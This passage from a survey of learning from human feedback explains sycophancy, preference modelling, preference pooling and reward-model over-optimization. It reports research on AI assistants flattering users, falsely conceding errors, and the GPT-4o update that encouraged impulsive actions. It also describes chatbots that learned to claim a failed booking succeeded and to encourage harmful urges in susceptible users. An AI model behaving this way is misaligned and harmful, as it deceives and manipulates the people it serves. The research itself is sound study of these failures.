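Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed feedback caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But the models were small, and people with more time might have caught more errors. In the programming task, the researchers did not have enough human evaluations, so they used the two simple tests in place of human judgement during training.

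People may also prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval in this and other unwanted ways. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one assistant wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

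To look for a cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic's helpful assistant. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors that a response would win. But no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses. Optimizing against one of Anthropic's preference models increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human feedback is at most part of the explanation.

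In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

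Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Users' approval was part of both the training signal and the test, and such a test is unlikely to reveal that users approve of the wrong things.

Newer measurements suggest that people's preference for agreement is weaker than this episode might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They used a language model to grade how agreeable responses were in three sets of human comparisons. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, a dataset with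 annotators from five countries.

The gaps were often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Training on human feedback can therefore make models sycophantic, but how strongly depends on who gives the feedback and what they judge.

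Researchers knew that evaluators could be mistaken. Whitehead warned about naive critics, the evaluators of the 2017 gripper thought it was grasping an object when it only looked that way on camera, and Leike and colleagues proposed having AI help evaluators. OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy before its 2025 update. It knew that users could approve of bad behaviour, but still gave their approval more weight than its testers' doubts.

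### Mistakes are random

A person who makes mistakes can still teach a program if the mistakes do not consistently favour anything. The usual way to describe such a person is the noisy-choice model, often called the *Boltzmann model*. It is the Bradley–Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used, with an added measure of the person's reliability, β:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))]

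Here r is the value the person places on each option. Someone with a very high β almost always picks the better option, while someone with a β of zero chooses at random. At values in between, mistakes become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. With a β of 1, the two formulas are the same. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general model as useful and widely used, but note that it has critics.

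Suppose a user tells a chatbot that antibiotics cure colds. A reply that corrects the user is worth 1 point and a reply that agrees is worth 0. Labelers with a β of 1 will choose the correction 73 percent of the time, and a reward model can recover the 1-point difference from their choices. Now suppose that one in five of those choices is a random click. The labelers then choose the correction 68 percent of the time, and the reward model learns a difference of only 0.78 points, but it still scores the correction higher.

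A consistent bias has a different effect. If labelers like being agreed with and unknowingly add 1.5 points to any reply that agrees with them, they will choose the correction only 38 percent of the time, and the reward model will learn to score agreement half a point higher.

| Labelers | How often they choose the correction | Learned advantage of the correction | How often the trained chatbot agrees |
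|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 73% | +1.00 | Less than 0.1% |
| Noisy, with one random click in five | 68% | +0.78 | Less than 0.1% |
| Noisy, with a bias toward agreement | 38% | −0.50 | 97% |

The last column is calculated for a chatbot that agreed 20 percent of the time before training, with a penalty of strength 0.1 for drifting from the original model. In the biased case, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. A bias that leads raters to favor agreement in 62 percent of comparisons therefore produces a chatbot that agrees 97 percent of the time. Collecting more labels would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

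If the chatbot also had a coded reward for medical accuracy, its developers could notice when that reward conflicted with the human feedback and rely on the reward instead. In Griffith and colleagues' games, for instance, the agent's experience of scoring points could eventually outweigh a trainer's bias.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which labelers' bias becomes a reward for agreement. If the noisy-choice model fits the labels, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one are positive. Labelers can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward model that favours correction. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time in nine pairs and 1 percent of the time in a tenth, where agreement would be dangerous.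 The log-odds are about 0.405 in each of the nine pairs, or about 3.6 in total, and about −4.6 in the tenth. The average is negative, so the reward model favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of these questions, the models gave higher average scores to agreement than to correction. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The researchers derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false.

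The noisy-choice model can also mislead a program that learns from demonstrations. Suppose a driver steers the corridor robot to a nearby square worth 1 point because they cannot see a charger worth 10 points farther away. A program that models all mistakes as random will infer that the charger is worth little more than the square. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares programs given a person's type of irrationality with programs that assume random mistakes by default. This default harmed inference far more than the differences between types of irrationality did.

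Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias in a person's behaviour, if designed to do harm, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Better models of people should therefore help. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) presents a model that allows for systematic mistakes and that predicted people's behaviour better than the standard model in the paper's experiments.

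Researchers had examined this assumption repeatedly and kept using it. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) say this is mainly because simple models of people make learning more tractable. They call for models that account for a person's personality, circumstances and changes over time. They welcome the *B-Pref* tests' simulated teachers, some of which make systematic mistakes, but note that they are not based on human data or on research into cognitive biases.

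A labeler's condition can also affect the feedback they give. Metz and colleagues include the person's knowledge and exhaustion in their formal description of feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit datasets for bias caused by changes in raters' state, on the premise that a reward model can learn such a bias and training can then amplify it. Errors would average out if tired labelers clicked at random, but if they all started to prefer shorter answers, the reward model would learn that preference as part of the goal.

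### One person can stand for another

Everyone who knows where the charger is will approve of the same moves by the corridor robot, so a designer can replace one trainer with another or pool their feedback. Knox and Stone's nine Tetris trainers were interchangeable in the same way, since they were all told to earn the highest score. If two of them disagreed about a move, at least one had probably made a mistake, whereas two people who disagree about a chatbot's reply may both be right about what they want.

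Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when it pools such people's judgements. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects those judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a labeler's identity. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that works the same way.

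In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and do not want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 60 percent of customers are in this group, and the chatbot can offer essay tips, details of the grant, or both.

| Customers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
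|---|---|---|---|
| High-income (60%) | Essay tips | Both | Grant details |
| Low-income (40%) | Both | Grant details | Essay tips |

Essay tips beat each alternative by 60 percent to 40, for an average of 60 percent. "Both" gets 40 percent against essay tips and 100 percent against grant details, for an average of 70 percent. Grant details average 20 percent. The reward model therefore ranks "both" highest, even though a majority prefers essay tips.

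This result depends on the company including grant details on their own, a response that nobody ranks first. Without that response, essay tips would beat "both" by 60 percent to 40, and low-income students would hear nothing about the grant. High-income customers could also make essay tips win by falsely claiming to prefer grant details to "both", which would lower the average for "both" to 40 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this incentive to misreport as a weakness of RLHF.

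Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose reading about the grant annoys a high-income student by 1 point and benefits a low-income student by 20. Mentioning the grant would benefit students by 7.4 points on average, but the comparisons would look the same if the low-income student gained only 1 point. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The noisy-choice model makes this worse because it treats disagreement as indifference. A firm 60–40 split between two groups produces the same learned difference, about 0.41 points, as a crowd in which everyone slightly prefers the same response.

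Siththaranjan and colleagues address this with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that the people giving feedback, or the instructions they were following, may be in conflict. They tested this on Anthropic's combined comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. A standard reward model scored the dangerous reply higher for 25.1 percent of the prompts. A model that scored each reply by the bottom of its range did so for 13.4 percent, and was only 2 percentage points less accurate at recognising helpful replies to ordinary requests.

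Judging replies by the bottom of the range gives great weight to whoever objects most. That may be wise when they object to dangerous help, but in other cases it could give control to a small group with extreme views. Developers could also replace the Borda count with another voting rule, which Siththaranjan and colleagues explore. But Lambert and colleagues point to results in *social choice theory*, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, which show that no method can satisfy every criterion of fairness at once. One criterion in Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem is that the choice between two options should not depend on a third, and the Borda count fails it in the example above.

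Instead of pooling preferences, a company might let users choose a model that suits them, which Lambert and colleagues suggest as a possible improvement. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues personalized 14 models by giving them a description of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points.

Data on how much raters disagree are hard to interpret. Lambert and colleagues report that people and reward models agree on only about 60 to 75 percent of comparisons, but this figure combines labelers' mistakes, real differences of opinion and failures of the reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that as the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, raters' preference for agreeable replies grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers. The two groups also had different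 instructions and saw different conversations, so the contrast does not show that their values differed.

Pooling preferences fits Lambert and colleagues' idea of a presumption better than the other practices discussed here. Researchers knew that people differ, and Cobot's developers had given each user a separate policy in 2000. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of a particular group. But training a single reward model on everyone's labels requires a rule for settling disagreements, and the usual method applies the Borda count, though no one chose it.

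### The agent does not change the person

A Tetris trainer who grows fond of an agent may start praising mediocre moves, but the praise doesn't change how many lines the agent clears. But if the trainer's approval is the goal, an agent can succeed by changing what the trainer approves of.

Knox and colleagues suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and MacGlashan and colleagues later found that people's feedback does depend on the learner's earlier behaviour. But in both cases the trainer still wanted the agent to do the same task. The problem is harder when the agent's actions change what the person wants.

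Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the Markov decision process to cover this case. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the parameters θ of the human's reward function are unknown to the robot but never change. Carroll and colleagues let θ stand for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, and allowed the agent's actions to alter it. The transition function becomes:

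T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The agent's action aₜ now affects both the next state of the world, sₜ₊₁, and the person's next state of mind, θₜ₊₁. The same event can therefore earn different rewards depending on the person's state of mind when they judge it.

In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first and would rate the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. Showing him nothing earns 0, while showing him ten and collecting his rating each time earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A system that maximizes his ratings will therefore convert him, although by his original standards the ten are worth −1,000.

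Judging everything by a person's original standards would protect Bob, but it would also prevent desirable changes. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while the user still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would otherwise have questioned them.

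Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded some questionable influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. They also showed that the numbers in Bob's example could describe influence that seems good, as when a student might hate the first piano lesson and love the later ones. A reward function alone cannot distinguish teaching from manipulation, so somebody has to make a moral judgement about the influence. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

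*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when it is rewarded according to users' ratings, with language models playing the users. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage the users who rated encouragement highly.

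The therapy chatbot learned to do this even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, and it continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. To see why, suppose susceptible users give 1 point for encouragement and −1 for sensible advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.96 points per user, while tailoring the reply to each user earns 1. The advantage of tailoring shrinks as fewer users are susceptible, but it remains as long as any are.

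Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Adding safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's test scores. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying and more often discouraged users from booking, which is harder to spot.

These experiments are better evidence of an incentive to manipulate people than of how often real chatbots will do it. The simulated users were not meant to be typical, and the researchers told some of them to be gullible. Most of the chatbots also exploited weaknesses users already had, over one or two messages, rather than gradually changing what users wanted, as in Bob's case. Williams and colleagues considered repeated trials with real users too costly and possibly unethical.

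OpenAI's withdrawn update provides some evidence from real use. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It did not say that the model had changed anyone's preferences.

Paid labelers are less exposed to this kind of targeting because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can learn tricks that work on labelers in general, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but not ones tailored to a particular labeler. Williams and colleagues note an exception for projects such as Bai and colleagues', in which the crowdworkers who rated the assistant also conversed with it and could reveal something about themselves.

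## Inherited assumptions about reward and how success is measured

A coded reward function gives a number for each step, and the score for a whole run is the sum of those numbers. The same step always earns the same number. A higher total is better by the designer's own standard, and anyone who knows the formula can check how well an agent has done. Whitehead, Lin, and Knox and Stone could rely on these properties because somebody had already set the goal. Once people's judgements defined the goal, each property became an assumption about people that might be wrong.

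### Judgements as sums of rewards

The 2017 preference system assumed that people compare two clips by the total reward in each. When designers code the reward themselves, adding up rewards is how they define the objective, and they don't need to believe that people think this way. Adding up rewards became a theory of human judgement when researchers began to infer rewards from people's choices.

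Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this theory against an alternative. They call a clip's total reward its *partial return*. The usual model, which is the Bradley–Terry formula rearranged, is:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp[Σr(B) − Σr(A)])

Their alternative uses *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

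regret(A) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp[regret(A) − regret(B)])

V\*(s) is the best return the agent can expect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the best it can expect after taking action a there. If every action in a clip is the best one available, the clip's regret is zero.

The two models give different results for a corridor robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charger. Both clips below start on square 5, and rewards are not discounted.

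| | Clip A: squares 5, 4, 3 | Clip B: squares 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best return from the last square | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

A person is equally likely to choose either clip under the partial-return model but chooses clip A 98 percent of the time under the regret model, which is surely closer to the truth.

To compare the models on real choices, Knox and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers clips of a delivery van on a grid of 100 squares. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually lost a little for each move. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. A model that gave every actual choice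 a probability of 57 percent would have a loss of about 0.57, so even the regret model's predictions were far from precise.

With enough data, both models led to nearly optimal driving, but the regret model needed fewer preferences. The researchers had also collected extra comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, which, without them, did worse than random driving. However, they had taught all participants the reward function, expressed in dollars, beforehand. Like the dog-training experiments, this one concerns how people express a goal they were given.

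Partial return also leaves part of the goal undetermined. Adding 2 points to every step's reward raises the totals of equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. But the corridor robot would now earn 1 point per step instead of losing 1, so it would do best by never reaching its charger. Making every run the same length avoids this problem, which may be partly why Christiano and colleagues did this.

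*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret, researchers who assumed partial return have been learning an approximation of the *optimal advantage function*, which is regret with the sign reversed, rather than a reward. In the corridor, a step toward the charger has an optimal advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, although both have a true reward of −1.

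Mistaking the optimal advantage for a reward does little harm if the learned function is exact. Using it as a reward is equivalent to adding potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential, so the same policies stay optimal and the agent learns faster. This may help explain why preference learning has worked well with a poor theory of how people judge. It also means a single comparison can serve both purposes of human feedback, specifying the goal and making it easier to reach.

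Errors in the learned function can matter more. Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the value of every step. If that constant is 1.5, a step toward the charger is worth 1.5 and a step away is worth −0.5, so the robot gains a point each time it steps back and forth, and it never docks. Knox and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, in which the agent takes the action with the highest learned value and does not sum values across steps. TAMER used its predictions of approval in the same way.

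Chatbot developers typically score a whole reply at once and train the model to maximize each reply's score separately, ignoring later turns in the conversation. Ignoring them is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but it makes sense if the scores are advantages, because an advantage already reflects the reply's long-term effects.

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) questioned two other assumptions of the usual model, that every moment in a clip counts equally and that each reward depends only on the current state and action. The second assumption fails for a double backflip, because the judge has to remember how many times the robot has turned. Their reward model uses the clip's history and can give some moments more weight. With 300 human comparisons, a simulated robot trained using this model learned to do double backflips, while one trained using a standard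 reward model did not.

### Preferences that stay the same

The regret model still assumes a single, unchanging reward function, under which the same step always has the same regret. But the dog trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' study judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved earlier. They rated single steps rather than comparing clips, so this does not refute the regret model, but it does show that feedback can change while the task stays the same.

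Lambert and colleagues trace the assumption to the settings in which reinforcement learning developed, where designers expect rewards to be "stable and determinative". That expectation was harmless in Tetris, where a cleared line is worth the same in every game. People's preferences, however, change with experience and context. Labelers' preferences may shift while they judge a long series of examples, although training treats those judgements as independent. How an interface displays the options can also affect what people choose.

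Pooling judgments from different times can produce a preference that nobody had. Suppose labelers choose detailed answers over brief ones 73 percent of the time in January. By June they are familiar with the assistant and choose brief answers 73 percent of the time. A reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from both months will score the two kinds of answer equally. Using only the June labels would fix this but throw away half the data.

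Early researchers made some allowance for change. Whitehead, for example, let the critic's comments fade. Carroll and colleagues later analysed the harder case in which the agent changes what a person wants. However, the main experiments on optimizing reward models still use a fixed judge.

### More reward is better

Lambert and colleagues also list the assumption that a higher reward means better behaviour. This assumption sometimes failed with coded rewards, as the bicycle that rode in circles showed. With a reward model, the problem is built into the method, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including responses the model overrates. *Over-optimization* occurs when the predicted reward keeps rising but the quality it is supposed to measure stops improving or falls.

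Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Doing so with people would have required too many labels, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

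They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of the log ratio that Ziegler and colleagues used in their penalty. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

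Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes the initial improvement and β the damage from optimizing too far. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. It then falls back to its starting level of zero at d = 5. The researchers proposed this formula from tests with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

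Larger proxies and more labels generally gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. It had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as true quality does, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is truly better by 1 point on average. Optimizing then improves quality by less than the increase in score, but it still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding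 length after extra length has stopped being useful.

This suggests collecting new labels as the responses change. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeatedly retrained reward models with updated feedback in a controlled benchmark and found that over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round, but some ways of starting each new round often failed to undo early over-optimization.

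More labels help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model. When labels are the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 percent. Developers should therefore increase K only in proportion to the logarithm of M, or they risk over-optimizing. The formula closely fit experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but these again used another reward model in place of people.

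Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The problem persists with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on rubric scores. Its gold score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then fell to about 28 percent, while the proxy score rose to 72 percent. In a similar science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

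Recent work has also narrowed down which errors in a proxy matter. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy mainly needs to be accurate about the best responses, since optimization concentrates on them. *CARE* (2026) adds that those responses keep changing, so it revises the rubric during training, much as Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels.

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount, which does no harm because the ranking stays correct. It also describes a 2025 analysis of methods such as best-of-n, in which true quality can improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover.

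Researchers have examined this assumption more thoroughly than the others discussed here. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out another source of error, the gap between people's labels and what people want. The experiment cannot measure that gap because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

### Success as a known score

The same limitation affects much of the evidence that learning from feedback works. Knox and Stone scored TAMER agents by a hidden reward. Christiano and colleagues scored their agents the same way, and their synthetic oracle used the hidden reward to choose between clips. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* work in a similar way. Lee and colleagues score an agent by dividing its average return under the known reward function by the return of an agent trained directly on that function. Later work such as *RIME* (2024) uses the same kind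 of "scripted teacher".

This check was reasonable when people were there to speed up learning, because the score was the goal. When people are there to specify the goal, they have to turn what they want into judgements, and an algorithm has to turn those judgements into behaviour. The check covers only the second step, because a scripted teacher's judgements match its goal by design, apart from any errors the researchers add on purpose. It therefore shows whether an algorithm can recover a goal that somebody has already written down, but not whether it would capture one that nobody has.

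For example, a scripted teacher for the corridor robot might prefer whichever clip ends closer to the charger. A robot that learned this preference perfectly would get the highest score. The owner might also want it to move quietly at night, but waking the household would not change the score.

Scripted teachers usually compare clips by their total reward, so testing with them favours methods that assume people do the same. Kim and colleagues found that people and scripted teachers often disagreed about the same clips. A scripted teacher could miss, for instance, that an agent was facing the right way. Standard reward models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones on some tasks, which suggests that tests with scripted teachers can make a method look better than it is. Such tests can also make a method look worse. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*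 (2023), one version of Kim and colleagues' method did much worse with scripted teachers than with people.

Language models have no game score, so their developers often evaluate them by *win rates*, the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Win rates can measure success at tasks with no coded reward, such as writing a tactful letter. But if the judges share the labelers' weaknesses, a model can raise its win rate by exploiting those weaknesses, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A different judge can sometimes expose the problem, as in the 2024 study of direct alignment methods, where win rates judged by the language model GPT-4 revealed over-optimization.

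Developers also test reward models before using them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one acceptable response above three others. The researchers chose tests of correctness partly because preferences are subjective. Testing correctness makes the results easier to interpret, but it again measures success against a known answer.

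How well such a benchmark predicts results depends on how developers use the reward model. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 responses. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where scores predicted results much less well. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they had been built from a different model than the one being trained. The researchers concluded that a good score is necessary for successful training but not sufficient.

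*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between responses. The models were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but they often gave unsound reasons for correct choices. For example, a model might prefer a comforting reply because it uses bullet points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct choices with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct choices with unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
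|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

When Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B separately to train the same language model, the reward rose steadily both times. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The unsound reasons may explain the difference, since a language model can learn to supply bullet points instead of comfort. The language model also belonged to the same family as Qwen3-14B, which may have made training with Qwen3-14B more effective, given Malik and colleagues' findings.

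Accuracy can mislead for other reasons too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks often use responses unlike those the reward model will judge in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally gave better results, but the link weakened when the benchmark's prompts differed from those in later use. Prediction is harder still when users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, although the two older tests it compared did worse, at 0.14 or less.

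The main defence of these substitutes, which Lee and colleagues gave for *B-Pref*, is that real people are too slow for comparing many algorithms. A scripted teacher also treats every algorithm the same way and lets researchers change one kind of mistake at a time. This is a good argument for using scripted teachers to compare algorithms. A method that cannot recover a known goal from perfect labels is unlikely to discover an unknown one from real people. But a method that passes still needs testing with people, ideally people who were free to choose the goal. Even Kim and colleagues, who called for a new benchmark because scripted teachers can give misleading results, labelled the clips themselves and measured success mainly by existing task scores.

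## How the change of purpose affected research priorities

Researchers kept testing agents against known scores even after many stopped assuming that anyone could write the score down. Other parts of their work changed more. Surveys redefined the scope of the field, reward models became a subject of study, and safety researchers disagreed over whether the work had improved safety at all.

### Reasons given in twelve papers

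Each of the twelve papers below introduced or extended a way of using human input, and together they cover the main lines of work since 1991. The last column classifies the researchers' stated reason for involving people, which can differ from what those people did in the experiments.

| Year | Work | Reason for involving people | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Whitehead | To reduce the agent's search | Speed-up |
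| 1992 | Lin | To show the agent how to reach rewards | Speed-up |
| 1996 | Maclin and Shavlik | To earn more reward through advice | Speed-up |
| 2001 | Isbell and colleagues | To learn what users enjoy | Specification |
| 2004 | Abbeel and Ng | To find weights that are hard to write down | Specification |
| 2009 | Knox and Stone | To save trials and do without a coded reward | Both |
| 2011 | Akrour and colleagues | To rank behaviour when rewards are hard to define | Specification |
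| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | To convey goals that are hard to code | Specification |
| 2017 | Deep TAMER | To learn from less data | Speed-up |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | To make a model follow users' intentions | Specification |
| 2024 | Luo and colleagues | To help a robot master tasks within hours | Speed-up |
| 2026 | Deng and colleagues | To guide a robot's practice | Speed-up |

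All three papers from the 1990s justify human feedback only as a way to speed up learning. All four from 2001 to 2011 justify it as a way to specify values, though Knox and Stone also cite faster learning. After 2011, the justification mostly depends on whether the application is robotics or chatbots.

The sample is small and deliberately varied, so the tally means little. Replacing one of the recent robotics papers with another on chatbots would reverse the balance since 2017. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, Luo and colleagues' robot learns what counts as success from images that people labelled, although the operator is mainly there to correct it. The table does show that both reasons were in use by 2001 and that neither has replaced the other.

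A bibliometric study could show how common each reason for using human feedback was in a given year. Metz and colleagues did some of the groundwork with a keyword search of journals and conferences, which left them with 141 papers from 2008 to 2024, but they aimed to classify kinds of feedback, not to count these reasons.

### How surveys drew the field's borders

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) wrote *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* for specialists in human–computer interaction. They name three obstacles to using machine learning in companion robots or self-driving cars: specifying the problem correctly, learning from fewer samples, and adapting to individual users. They present human involvement as a way to tackle all three. They also classify training as reward shaping whether the trainer adds praise to an existing reward or provides the only reward.

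Their table of selected works has 22 entries, grouped by the part of the learner that a person adjusts. Eight concern the reward function, eight the agent's exploration, three its policy and three its value estimates. Half of the reward entries supplement a reward the agent already has. In this grouping, defining the goal is one of several things a person might do.

Kaufmann and colleagues drew a tighter border. They concentrate on work that meets four conditions:

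1. The system learns a reward model and uses it to train a policy.
2. Human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective.
3. People give the feedback interactively while the agent is learning.
4. The agent does not have to wait for the person, who need not be present all the time.

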